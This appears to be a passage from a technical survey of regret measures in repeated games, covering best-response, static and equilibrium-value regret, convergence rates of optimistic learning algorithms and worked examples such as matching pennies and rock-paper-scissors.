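Best-response regret is never negative, so one player's regret cannot offset another's, as it can with static regret. If every player's best-response regret is sublinear, the average gap goes to zero, and all but a vanishing share of the rounds are close to equilibrium. This is usually called *random-iterate convergence*, because a round picked at random is then likely to be close to equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (2026) notes that it is weaker than *last-iterate convergence*, in which the gap of the current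 round itself goes to zero. *Best-iterate convergence* is weaker still, requiring only that at least one of the rounds so far has a small gap.

One player's regret alone is weak evidence of how close play is to equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the column player alternates between heads and tails and the row player always matches, the row player has no best-response regret, but the gap is always 2 because the column player loses every round.

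The identity also gives bounds on best-response regret. If the gap in every round $t$ is at most $C/\sqrt t$, no player's best-response regret exceeds $2C\sqrt T$. If the gap is at most $C/t$, the bound is $C(1+\ln T)$.

### Self-play in zero-sum games

Ordinary Hedge does badly on this measure. In the continuous-time matching pennies example, the gap never fell below 0.6, so the total gap is at least $0.6T$.

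The optimistic gradient method does better. A player using it keeps a base strategy, and after each round moves it a small step in the direction of the payoffs that each action would have earned, then replaces the result with the nearest probability distribution. Before playing, the player takes one extra step from the base strategy in the direction of the last round's payoffs, using them as a forecast of the next round's.

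Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if both players of a fixed zero-sum game do this, each has best-response regret of order $\sqrt T$. The proof has three steps.

1. The inequality of Syrgkanis and colleagues limits how far the strategies can move, as it does for Optimistic Hedge. With a small step size, their squared movements over the whole game add up to less than some constant $C$.
2. If a player could gain a lot by switching to another strategy, its next gradient step is large. What a player misses in a round is therefore at most a constant times the distance that its strategy moves.
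3. If the squares of $T$ numbers add up to at most $C$, the numbers themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{CT}$. The total movement is therefore of order $\sqrt T$, and so is the total of missed gains.

The result covers optimistic mirror descent with any smooth regularizer, the function that determines how a player's strategy responds to payoffs. Hedge is also a mirror descent algorithm, but its regularizer is not smooth, and the second step fails. Hedge updates probabilities by multiplying them, so if an action has a probability of one in a billion, that probability hardly changes even when the action has become much better than the others.

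### Logarithmic regret

Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, improved $\sqrt T$ to $\log T$. Their result covers smooth monotone games, which can have many players. Let $V(s)$ be the list of every player's loss gradient with respect to its own strategy when the players use the strategies $s$. The game is monotone if

$$\langle V(s)-V(s'),\,s-s'\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for all } s,s'.$$

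In a two-player zero-sum game, this product is always 0. Monotone games also include networks of two-player games whose payoffs sum to zero overall.

The accelerated optimistic gradient method is the optimistic gradient method with an added pull towards the starting strategy. In round $t$, it moves the strategy back by a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the distance to that starting point. This pull, which optimization researchers call Halpern iteration, dampens the circling. Static regret against arbitrary opponents is worse if the pull fades too slowly, and convergence may be slower if it fades too quickly. With the right schedule, the gap in round $t$ is of order $1/t$, so each player's best-response regret is of order $\log T$.

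Cai and Zheng compare the method with four others, using suitable step sizes for each.

| Method | Best-response regret in self-play | Sublinear static regret against any opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | proportional to $T$ | yes |
| Extragradient | $\sqrt T$ | no |
| Optimistic gradient | $\sqrt T$ | yes |
| Extra anchored gradient | $\log T$ | no |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | $\log T$ | yes |

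The extragradient method takes a trial step, then uses the payoff gradient there to step from the original point. The extra anchored gradient method also pulls play towards the starting point. The accelerated optimistic gradient method needs smaller steps against arbitrary opponents than in self-play, so Cai and Zheng give a version in which each player shortens its steps if its payoff gradients change a lot from round to round. This version has static regret of order $\sqrt T$ against any opponents and best-response regret of order $\log T$ in self-play, without communication between the players.

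Another way to reach $\log T$ is for both players to run Optimistic Hedge and play their average strategies, which are very close to equilibrium. But to update Optimistic Hedge, a player needs to know what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest Hedge strategy, which the opponent is no longer playing. Anagnostides and colleagues first solved this by assuming that each player can try out a second strategy in every round and see its payoffs. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) removes the need for the second strategy.

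Let $\hat x_t$ and $\hat y_t$ be the strategies that Optimistic Hedge recommends to the players, who keep them private. In round $t$ they play the averages

$$x_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat x_s,\qquad y_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat y_s.$$

The row player sees $g_t$, the payoffs of its actions against $y_t$. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so $t\,g_t$ is the sum of the payoffs against $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_t$, and the row player can subtract the earlier ones:

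$$\hat g_t=t\,g_t-\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\hat g_s.$$

The result is exactly what the row player would have seen if the column player had played $\hat y_t$. Both private runs therefore proceed as in ordinary self-play, while the strategies that the players actually use have a gap of order $1/t$ in every round. With $m$ and $n$ actions, Tsuchiya gives the bound on each player's best-response regret as

$$(2\ln(mn)+1)(\ln T+1).$$

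For ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, this is 104, or about 0.01 per round. After a million rounds it is still only 151.

The regret of this method can grow as $\log T$. Tsuchiya constructs a game in which one action always earns $\Delta$ more than every other action. Optimistic Hedge soon settles on that action, but a player who plays averages keeps giving some probability to the others. If the probabilities that the private run put on the worse actions in the early rounds add up to $K$, the average in round $t$ still gives those actions a probability of $K/t$. The resulting regret of $\Delta K/t$ per round adds up to an amount proportional to $\ln T$. With $m$ actions and a step size of 1/2, Tsuchiya proves that the player's regret is at least about $\ln m\,\ln(T+1)$, roughly a quarter of the upper bound when both players have many actions.

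### Can players do better than log T?

Tsuchiya's lower bound applies only to time-averaged Optimistic Hedge, and other algorithms might do better. Anagnostides and colleagues conjectured that $\log T$ is unavoidable even if players can try a second strategy in each round. The question still appears to be open at the end of 2026.

*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (November 2026) proves lower bounds on static regret for all deterministic algorithms, and these also apply to best-response regret. The proof builds the payoff table while the two algorithms run. In each round, it adds a term that changes the game without changing anything the players have already seen. About half of the remaining actions stay indistinguishable at each step, so this can continue for a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions. The gap is at least 1/3 in each of these rounds.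 For example, for any two deterministic algorithms with 1,000 actions each, there is a game that keeps the gap this large for the first seven rounds. The bound stops growing after the logarithmic number of rounds, so it does not rule out best-response regret that stays below a constant forever.

No gradient-based method can guarantee a gap in round $T$ that shrinks faster than $1/T$ in every monotone game. However, the hardest game may be different for each $T$, so this limit does not settle the question either. To prove a $\log T$ lower bound, we would need one game in which the gap stays around $1/t$ for most rounds.

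All these results assume full feedback. With bandit feedback, optimistic algorithms that also observe the opponent's actions have a total gap of order $\sqrt T$, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that if players see only their own rewards, the root-mean-square error of the final round's strategies cannot shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$, although the average strategies can converge at $T^{-1/2}$. Learning is difficult here because an opponent's equilibrium strategy can make all of the learner's actions equally good. As the opponent approaches that strategy, the differences between the learner's payoffs shrink and take more rounds to detect.

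### Where Optimistic Hedge goes wrong

Plain Optimistic Hedge, without the averaging, has a static regret that stays below a constant in every zero-sum game. Its total gap can nevertheless be almost proportional to $T$. Cai and colleagues show this with a family of small games in which the row player pays the column player these amounts:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $0.5+\delta$ | 0.5 |
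| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Here $\delta$ is a small positive number. At equilibrium, the row player plays Top with probability $1/(1+\delta)$ and the column player plays Left with probability $1/(2+2\delta)$. With $\delta=0.01$ these are about 99% and 49.5%.

Suppose that $\delta=0.01$, both players start at 50%, and their step size is 0.1. The game then goes approximately as follows.

| Rounds | Row player | Column player | Equilibrium gap |
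|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 130 | Top rises from 50% to 99% | Left falls from 50% to 8% | falls from 0.25 to below 0.01 |
| 130 to 2,600 | stays at almost 100% Top | Left climbs back to 50% | about 0.01 or less |
| 2,600 to 5,100 | stays at almost 100% Top | Left climbs on to 92% | rises to 0.43 |

At first, Right is much better than Left for the column player, because the row player often plays Bottom. As the column player moves to Right, Top becomes much better for the row player, who moves there. By about round 130, the row player plays Top so often that Left becomes better for the column player, but by at most 0.01 per round. Because this advantage is so small, the column player needs about 2,500 rounds to undo the preference for Right it has built up.

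During this time the gap is tiny and the players seem to have settled down, but Top keeps earning the row player up to 0.42 more per round than Bottom would, and Hedge adds up these advantages. By round 2,600, Top has a lead of nearly 700 points, and the probability of Bottom is below one in $10^{29}$. Then the column player's share of Left passes 49.5%, and Bottom becomes the better choice. The row player does not react, because Bottom first has to make up the 700 points. By round 5,100, the row player is losing 0.51 per round when it would lose 0.08 with Bottom. It starts to move only then, and the players begin a new and slightly smaller lap.

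The total gap over these 5,100 rounds is more than 600, or about 0.13 per round, and nearly all of it is the row player's best-response regret. The two players' static regrets together stay below 15 however long they play. Static regret stays small because the good and bad stretches for Bottom almost cancel. By round 5,100, always playing Top and always playing Bottom would have given the row player nearly the same total loss, so no fixed choice would have helped it much. The row player lost out by not switching between them, and static regret does not measure that loss.

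Cai and colleagues prove that the bad stretch begins after at most about $(1/\delta)\log(1/\delta)$ rounds and lasts for a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$. The average gap at the end of the bad stretch is therefore at least of order $1/\log T$. For every $T$, some game in this family has a total gap of at least order $T/\log T$. The logarithm comes from allowing for how late the bad stretch might begin, but in the example above the bad stretch takes up about half of the rounds.

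This does not contradict the convergence of Optimistic Hedge in such games. For one fixed game whose equilibrium uses every action with probability at least $\delta$, Cai and colleagues also prove that the total gap is at most of order $T^{3/4}/\sqrt\delta$, leaving out factors for the number of actions. This bound is sublinear, but it is only useful once $T$ is large compared with $1/\delta^2$, and a player who does not know the game cannot tell how long that will take. Still, in every two-by-two game with an equilibrium that uses every action, some round among the first $T$ has a gap of order $T^{-1/6}$ or less, whatever $\delta$ is. In the example, the gap is already below 0.01 at round 130. Before this result, researchers usually proved that a good round exists by showing that the average round is good, which is impossible here.

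The optimistic gradient method avoids the long delay because it does not accumulate Top's lead in total payoff. Once the probability of Top reaches 100%, further success for Top has no effect, so the player starts moving towards Bottom as soon as Bottom becomes better. The delay comes from keeping the full totals. Cai and colleagues also study a version of the optimistic gradient method that computes each strategy from the total payoffs of all past rounds, and it does even worse than Optimistic Hedge. No rate of decline in its average gap holds for all two-by-two games.

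### Beyond zero-sum games

Liu and colleagues showed that static regret can still stay below a constant in every game whose payoffs do not sum to zero. But Anagnostides and colleagues point out that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, efficient algorithms cannot in general keep best-response regret sublinear for all players in these games, even with only two.

Suppose that two efficient algorithms had sublinear best-response regret in every two-player game. By the sum identity, their average gap would go to zero, so some round would have a small gap. We could simulate both players, calculate the gap after each round, which is easy, and stop at the first round in which it is small. This would be an efficient method for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in any two-player game. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that no such method exists, even for a fixed, rough level of accuracy,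 if PPAD, a class of problems that includes equilibrium computation, takes nearly exponential time to solve. Under that assumption, the total regret in some games has to grow in proportion to $T$ over any number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game.

This argument concerns large games, because a computer can find an equilibrium of a small game by brute force. It also applies to players who know the whole payoff table, and even to players who cooperate in the computation.

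Players who know only their own payoffs face another obstacle, even in small games. Learning is *uncoupled* if no player's behaviour depends on the other players' payoff functions. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that if players adjust smoothly in continuous time, based only on the current strategies and their own payoffs, no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules with memory and random experimentation can get around this theorem by a kind of search, but Rubinstein's result implies that the search must be slow in some large games. In two-player zero-sum games, as Tsuchiya notes, being uncoupled is no restriction, because each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own.

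Potential games are easier than zero-sum games because plain gradient descent is enough. If all players take small gradient steps, the potential rises in each round by an amount proportional to the squared gap. Since the potential is bounded, Anagnostides and colleagues can bound the sum of the squared gaps by a constant. The total gap, and with it every player's best-response regret, is therefore at most of order $\sqrt T$.

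For general games, Anagnostides and colleagues turn to switch-limited benchmarks instead.

### Playing with outsiders

Low best-response regret in self-play guarantees nothing about how a method performs with players who use a different one. A recent example comes from *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026), where players choose among the same sets of resources, such as roads, and each resource costs more when more players use it. Players see the cost and the number of users only for the resources they picked.

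Such a game has exactly one equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. The potential has a single minimum when all players share a strategy, but it is not well behaved when their strategies differ. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty, weighted by $\rho$, for differing from the average player. Each player can estimate the average from the number of users it sees, so the players don't need to communicate. The penalty is zero when all strategies are the same, so it does not move the equilibrium.

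If all players use the algorithm, the expected gain any of them could make by deviating in round $t$ shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. Summing over $T$ rounds gives a best-response regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and static regret is no larger.

Suppose there are two players and two roads, A and B, and the cost of each road is the number of players on it. Player 2 always takes A, so player 1 should take B, which costs 1, while A costs 2. But the penalty pulls player 1 towards player 2's behaviour. Michou and colleagues show that player 1 ends up taking A with probability $1-1/\rho$, where $\rho$ must be greater than 1, and this is also player 1's regret per round. With $\rho=2$, player 1 keeps taking A half of the time. Player 2 never changes roads, so player 1's static regret and best-response regret are the same, and both grow in proportion to $T$.

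Without precautions, time-averaged Optimistic Hedge has a similar weakness, because the formula for $\hat g_t$ is correct only if the opponent is also playing averages. Suppose the column player in matching pennies repeatedly shows heads three times and then tails once. A switch in round $t$ makes the row player's formula produce a false payoff of about $2t$, and the row player's private strategy jumps to whichever side the column player showed last. The average of these private strategies settles near 75% heads. The row player then earns about 0.25 per round, but would have earned 0.5 by always showing heads, so its static regret grows by about 0.25 per round.

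Michou and colleagues suggest a remedy for their algorithm that builds on an idea from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Each player keeps an estimate of its static regret. If the estimate after $k$ rounds exceeds a threshold of order $k^{2/3}$, which should be rare when everyone follows the algorithm, the player permanently drops the penalty and switches to ordinary gradient descent. They have not analysed this version. The optimistic gradient and the accelerated optimistic gradient need no such switch, but their step sizes have to shrink when the opponent is unpredictable.

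## Comparing with the equilibrium value in every round

Best-response regret is always at least as large as static regret. Equilibrium-value regret has no fixed place in this order. In a fixed two-player zero-sum game, it is the smallest of the three. If the payoffs change between rounds, or if the players' interests are not directly opposed, it can be larger than static regret and sometimes larger than best-response regret.

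### The weakest test in a fixed zero-sum game

Let $x^*$ be an optimal strategy for the learner. It earns at least the game value $v$ against every opponent, so it would have earned at least $Tv$ over the whole game. The best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned at least as much as $x^*$, and a player who found the best reply in every round would have earned at least as much as that:

$$Tv\;\le\;\sum_{t}u(x^*,y_t)\;\le\;\max_x\sum_{t}u(x,y_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t}\max_x u(x,y_t).$$

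Subtracting the learner's actual payoff from the first, third and fourth expressions gives

$$R_{\text{EV}}(T)\;\le\;R_{\text{static}}(T)\;\le\;R_{\text{BR}}(T).$$

Ito and colleagues and Maiti and colleagues both prove the first inequality in this way. The difference between its two sides has a simple form. If $\bar y$ is the average of the opponent's strategies, then

$$R_{\text{static}}(T)-R_{\text{EV}}(T)=T\Bigl(\max_x u(x,\bar y)-v\Bigr).$$

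The bracket is the most a learner could have won against the opponent's average play, minus the value. If that average is an optimal strategy, the bracket is 0 and the two regrets are equal. They are also equal if the opponent has only one action, because the learner is then choosing among actions with fixed average payoffs.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the optimal strategy is to play each action with probability one third. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this strategy has an expected payoff of 0 in every round. Its expected equilibrium-value regret over $T$ rounds is therefore 0, but its expected static regret and best-response regret are both $T$, because scissors would have won every round.

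If the opponent alternates between paper and scissors instead, the benchmarks separate further.

| Benchmark | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Best guarantee from a single action | −1 |
| Game value | 0 |
| Best guarantee against the strategies the opponent used | 1/3 |
| Best fixed strategy in hindsight (scissors) | 1/2 |
| Best response in every round | 1 |

The first row is Ito and colleagues' benchmark for "pure-strategy maximin regret". It equals the game value if the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it is so low that a player who loses every round still meets it.

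The third row comes from *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studies games that move between several states and in which the learner never sees the opponent's actions. The paper calculates the value as if the opponent could choose only among the strategies it actually used. Here the learner can play rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, which earns 1/3 against both paper and scissors. If the opponent never changes strategy, this benchmark is the same as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. It falls as the opponent's play becomes more varied, and would drop to 0 if the opponent played rock even once.

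Maiti and colleagues argue, using rock-paper-scissors, that the weaker test of comparing with the equilibrium value is better than static regret for two self-interested players. Suppose the opponent plays rock about one third of the time, paper about two thirds and scissors never. Paper and scissors then each earn the learner about 1/3 per round. If the opponent shifts its probabilities by about $1/(16\sqrt T)$, one of the two becomes slightly better, but the learner cannot find out which in $T$ rounds. For any learner, some shift of this kind causes a static regret of at least $\sqrt T/128$. But a learner whose static regret is at most $T/10$ also wins at least $7T/30$ from this opponent. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent would lose more than 2,300 points to cause a regret that is only guaranteed to be at least about 0.8, so an opponent who cared about its own payoff would not do this.

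They also object that the best fixed strategy in hindsight depends on what the opponent did, while the game value does not. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) allows an opponent who knows the payoff table, the whole history and the learner's probabilities for the current round. Even against such an opponent, low equilibrium-value regret means that the learner's total payoff is close to $Tv$ or above it.

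The rock-paper-scissors argument is convincing about harm, since a learner that wins 7/30 per round is hardly harmed, but it is less convincing about learning. Against the same opponent, a uniform player earns 0 when it could have earned 1/3, and only static regret and best-response regret measure this shortfall. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether we want to know if the learner avoided harm or if it exploited a weak opponent.

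A learner also needs different knowledge to do well on each test. A learner who knows the payoff table can play $x^*$ and keep its equilibrium-value regret at or below 0. The table helps much less with static regret, which depends on predicting the opponent. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any two-by-two game with a single equilibrium that uses both actions, some opponent can cause static regret of order $\sqrt T$ even if the learner knows the table exactly.

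### When the payoffs change

Suppose that the learner chooses between rows A and B, and that the opponent's actions don't affect the payoffs. In odd rounds A has payoff 1 and B has payoff 0, and in even rounds these payoffs are swapped. Every round's game has value 1, so the values add up to $T$. If $T$ is even, always playing A gives a total payoff of $T/2$, and so does always playing B or any fixed mixture of the two. A learner who always plays A therefore has a static regret of 0 and an equilibrium-value regret of $T/2$, whereas in a fixed game equilibrium-value regret is never larger than static regret.

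This learner's best-response regret is also $T/2$. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the opponent's choice never affects the payoffs, the value of a round is the payoff of its best action, so equilibrium-value regret and best-response regret are the same. A learner could spot the alternation, but if a coin toss decides which row is better in each round, no learner can earn more than $T/2$ on average. Zhang and colleagues used the case of an irrelevant opponent to reject an earlier preprint's claim that an algorithm could always keep equilibrium-value regret to about $\sqrt T$.

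The proof for fixed games fails here because it needs one strategy $x^*$ that is optimal in every round. If there is such a strategy, the proof works however much the payoffs change. In matching pennies with stakes that go up and down, for example, a fair coin toss is optimal in every round, so equilibrium-value regret still cannot exceed static regret. If the optimal strategy $x_t^*$ does change, then for any fixed strategy $x$,

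$$R_{\text{EV}}(T)\;\le\;R_{\text{static}}(T)+\sum_{t}\lVert x_t^*-x\rVert_1,$$

where the last term adds up the differences between the probabilities in $x_t^*$ and $x$. Equilibrium-value regret can be much larger than static regret only if the optimal strategies stay far from every single fixed strategy.

Best-response regret remains an upper limit in changing zero-sum games. Since $v_t=\min_y\max_x u_t(x,y)$, the best reply to whatever the opponent plays in round $t$ earns at least $v_t$. The same is true for the opponent, so

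$$-R_{\text{BR}}^{\text{opponent}}(T)\;\le\;R_{\text{EV}}(T)\;\le\;R_{\text{BR}}^{\text{learner}}(T).$$

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* proves the single-round version of this for games with a pure equilibrium.

Best-response regret is a stronger measure than static regret, but equilibrium-value regret is not. The uniform player of rock-paper-scissors has low equilibrium-value regret and high static regret, while the learner who always plays A has the reverse. Zhang and colleagues accordingly call their version of equilibrium-value regret and static regret "generally incomparable", although dynamic regret has a reputation as the stronger measure and they introduce it that way in the context of online optimisation.

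All this applies to the sum of the rounds' values. The value of the summed game is a different benchmark, which is only $T/2$ in the example with rows A and B.

### When there are several equilibria

Suppose two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High, each earns 2. If both choose Low, each earns 1. If their choices differ, both earn 0. Now suppose both play Low in all $T$ rounds. A player who switched to High alone would earn 0, so the players are at an equilibrium, and each has zero static regret and zero best-response regret. But each would earn 2 per round at the better equilibrium, so each has an equilibrium-value regret of $T$ measured against that payoff.

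Here equilibrium-value regret is larger even than best-response regret. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where the best reply to any strategy earns at least the value. In the High-Low game, the best reply to Low earns 1, and a player can earn 2 only if the other also plays High. If one player makes the apparently sensible switch to High in every round while the other stays with Low, its payoff per round falls from 1 to 0 and its equilibrium-value regret doubles to $2T$. A large regret of this kind shows that the pair has done badly, but not which player should have acted differently.

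The size of the regret also depends on which equilibrium we choose. The High-Low game has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. For players who always choose Low, this gives three possible regrets:

| Equilibrium used as the benchmark | Payoff per round | Regret of a player at Low |
|---|---|---|
| Both play High | 2 | $T$ |
| Both play Low | 1 | 0 |
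| Both mix | 2/3 | $-T/3$ |

Zero-sum games avoid this problem because all their equilibria pay the same. Suppose $(x^*,y^*)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria. The opponent cannot gain by moving from $y^*$ to $y'$, and the learner cannot gain by moving from $x'$ to $x^*$, so

$$u(x^*,y^*)\le u(x^*,y')\le u(x',y').$$

Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal. This is why Zhang can use a single benchmark even when both players have many equilibrium strategies.

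In other games, one way to avoid choosing an equilibrium is to compare with the largest payoff the learner can guarantee whatever the others do. In the High-Low game this is 2/3, which the learner secures by playing High one third of the time. The proof at the start of this section still works because it used only the fact that $x^*$ guarantees a payoff, so regret against the guarantee is at most static regret in every fixed game. This also holds with more players, because the learner can treat all the others as one opponent with a joint action, as Liu, Luo and colleagues note.

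The guarantee is also the least demanding of the choices. No equilibrium can give a player less than the player's guarantee, since the player could switch to the guaranteeing strategy and do better. This makes the guarantee very easy to meet in games where players can gain by cooperating. In the High-Low game, two players who earn 2/3 each meet it, although both could have earned 2.

### The payoff from committing first

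A more ambitious benchmark is what the learner could earn by announcing its strategy and letting the opponent choose its best reply. Games played in this order are called Stackelberg games, and the first player is the leader. In a two-player zero-sum game, the leader's payoff is $v$, because by von Neumann's theorem neither player is worse off for committing first to a mixed strategy. In the High-Low game, a leader who commits to High gets High in reply and earns 2.

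In some games, no learner with low static regret can get the benefit of committing. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) gives an example in which one of the learner's rows is the best choice whatever the opponent does. A learner who always plays that row has no static regret and no best-response regret. But committing to other play would earn much more, because the opponent would reply differently. Every strategy that earns close to the best commitment payoff has static regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

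Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, compare static regret with what they call Stackelberg regret, whose benchmark is the fixed action that would have been best had the opponent responded to it. They find that either regret can be larger, depending on how the opponent's replies affect the learner.

- If the opponent's best reply to each action is also the reply that hurts the learner most, Stackelberg regret is at most static regret. The best action to commit to would have done at least as well against the opponent's actual replies, which were aimed at other actions, as against the replies aimed at it.
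- If the opponent's best reply is the one that helps the learner most, as in the High-Low game, Stackelberg regret is at least as large as static regret. The best fixed action in hindsight would have done at least as well if the opponent had adapted to it.

In games that fit neither description, the two measures can conflict. Chen and colleagues consider an email filter and senders who adjust their messages to get past it. The learner in their example chooses between two filters. The first makes mistakes on 20% of the messages adjusted to it, and the second on 25% of the messages adjusted to it, so the first is the better commitment. But the second would make mistakes on 5% of the messages adjusted to the first. A learner who always uses the first filter therefore has no Stackelberg regret and a static regret of 0.15 per round. A learner who always uses the second has a Stackelberg regret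 of 0.05 per round and no static regret, since the first filter would have got 90% of those messages wrong. In this example, every sequence of choices that keeps one regret sublinear makes the other grow in proportion to $T$.

Even if the players agree to aim for the commitment payoffs, they may be unable to reach them. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a leader and a follower who are both learning their payoffs from noisy rewards. The proof uses two games that differ in a single number. The leader chooses the row, the follower sees it and chooses the column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first. Both players use pure strategies.

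| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6, $\delta$ | 0.2, and 0 or $2\delta$ |
| Bottom | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain payoff is 0, the follower answers Top with Left. The leader prefers Top, so the benchmarks are 0.6 for the leader and $\delta$ for the follower. If the uncertain payoff is $2\delta$, the follower answers Top with Right, which leaves the leader with 0.2. The leader then prefers Bottom, which the follower answers with Left, so the benchmarks are 0.5 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower.

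When $\delta$ is around $1/\sqrt T$, the players cannot reliably tell the two games apart within $T$ rounds, so they have to play both in much the same way. The leader reaches 0.6 in the first game only if the players choose Top and Left in nearly every round. In the second game, the same play earns the follower almost nothing, while the follower's benchmark is 0.6. So at least one player's regret must grow in proportion to $T$ in at least one of the games. This would hold even if a single person made both choices and saw both rewards.

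A tiny change in one payoff moves the follower's benchmark from almost 0 to 0.6. By contrast, the value of a zero-sum game changes by at most $\varepsilon$ if no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so a learner with good estimates of the payoffs also has a good estimate of its benchmark.

Donahue and colleagues propose a more forgiving benchmark. For each $\varepsilon$ up to a set limit, they let the other player choose any action within $\varepsilon$ of its best, take the result that is worst for the player being judged, and add $\varepsilon$. The benchmark is the smallest of these sums. In the example, it is about 0.5 for the leader and close to 0 for the follower in both games, and the players can reach it by always choosing Bottom and Left.

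A learner who faces a learning opponent may also need a very long time to find the best commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which this takes exponentially many rounds in the number of actions if the opponent follows one common type of no-regret algorithm, but only polynomially many if the opponent meets a stricter regret condition.

### One learner or both players

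The signed formula suits a test of one learner because it does not penalize the learner for earning more than the equilibrium value. Zhang and colleagues judge both players by the absolute value, which can penalize a learner for winning, even in a fixed game. If the learner always plays scissors against an opponent who always plays paper, it earns $T$ over $T$ rounds, the most possible. Its static regret is 0 and its signed equilibrium-value regret is $-T$, but the absolute version is $T$, the worst possible score.

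For the pair, that score is reasonable, because the opponent has fallen short of its own value by $T$. Limiting both players' signed regrets also limits the absolute value, as *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* notes. Each signed regret is at most that player's static regret in a fixed zero-sum game, which gives

$$\lvert R_{\text{EV}}(T)\rvert\;\le\;\max\{R_1(T),R_2(T)\},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two static regrets. The absolute version is therefore still the weaker test if we compare it with the larger static regret of the two, but not if we compare it with the learner's alone.

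Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value after adding up the rounds, so gains and losses can cancel. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies, the row player's payoff is 1 away from the value in every round, but the differences add up to 0. Taking the absolute value in each round before adding would give 4.

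## What each measure says about distance from equilibrium

Play in a zero-sum game can be close to equilibrium in three senses. The payoff can be close to the game value, the equilibrium gap can be small, or the strategies can be close to equilibrium strategies. Strategies close to equilibrium guarantee a small gap, and a small gap guarantees a payoff close to the value.

To show this, let the distance between two strategies be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Always showing heads is then at distance 1 from tossing a fair coin. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, changing the opponent's strategy by a distance $d$ changes the payoff of any reply by at most $d$. At an equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ the best replies earn exactly the value, so at $(x,y)$ they can gain only as much as the strategies have moved:

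$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)\;\le\;\lVert x-x^*\rVert_1+\lVert y-y^*\rVert_1.$$

The payoff $u(x,y)$ and the value $v$ both lie between $\min_{y'}u(x,y')$ and $\max_{x'}u(x',y)$. These bounds differ by $\mathrm{gap}(x,y)$, so $\lvert u(x,y)-v\rvert\le\mathrm{gap}(x,y)$.

A payoff equal to the game's value does not imply a small gap. If the row player of matching pennies always shows heads while the column player tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff equals the value, but the gap is 1. The three regrets also differ in what they imply about the payoff and the gap, and the table shows what follows from each when it is sublinear for both players in a fixed two-player zero-sum game.

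| Regret | Average payoff close to the value | Average strategies have a small gap | Most rounds have a small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium-value | yes | no | no |
| Static | yes | yes | no |
| Best-response | yes | yes | yes |

### When only the payoff is close

A bound on one learner's equilibrium-value regret limits how far its average payoff can fall below the value of the game. The bound can hold because the learner played well or because its opponent played badly. If both players' regrets are at most $B$, the average payoff over $T$ rounds is within $B/T$ of the value.

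Players can earn the equilibrium value in every round and still be far from equilibrium. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors always play rock. Every round is a tie, so both have an equilibrium-value regret of 0. But each could win every round by switching to paper, so the gap is always 2, and each player's static regret is $T$. The two players' mistakes cancel within each round, unlike in the matching pennies cycle, where gains and losses cancel between rounds. Taking absolute values round by round would therefore not reveal these mistakes.

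A player's equilibrium-value regret can be small against every possible opponent even if its play stays far from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player could play rock until its total payoff falls below 0 and then mix uniformly forever. Its expected total loss is never more than 1, so its equilibrium-value regret is at most 1 against any opponent. But two such players would both play rock and tie forever, and so never reach the equilibrium of mixing uniformly.

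We can see what is missing by splitting the gap in two:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)=\Bigl(v-\min_{y'}u(x,y')\Bigr)+\Bigl(\max_{x'}u(x',y)-v\Bigr).$$

The first bracket is what the learner would lose, relative to the value of the game, against the worst possible opponent for its strategy. The second is the opponent's corresponding loss. Equilibrium-value regret includes only what a player lost to the opponent it actually met, so a player who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing by this measure if the opponent never plays paper.

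### When the average strategies are close

Static regret is large for both players when they always play rock. If both players' static regrets are small, their average strategies have a small gap. One small regret is not enough. If one player always plays scissors and the other always plays paper, the scissors player's static regret is 0, although its average strategy is far from uniform. The paper player's static regret is $2T$, since rock would have won every round.

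Static regret normally gives no information about individual rounds, as the cycle in matching pennies shows. To find out why, compare the players with an equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$. The actual payoffs cancel when we add the two regrets, so

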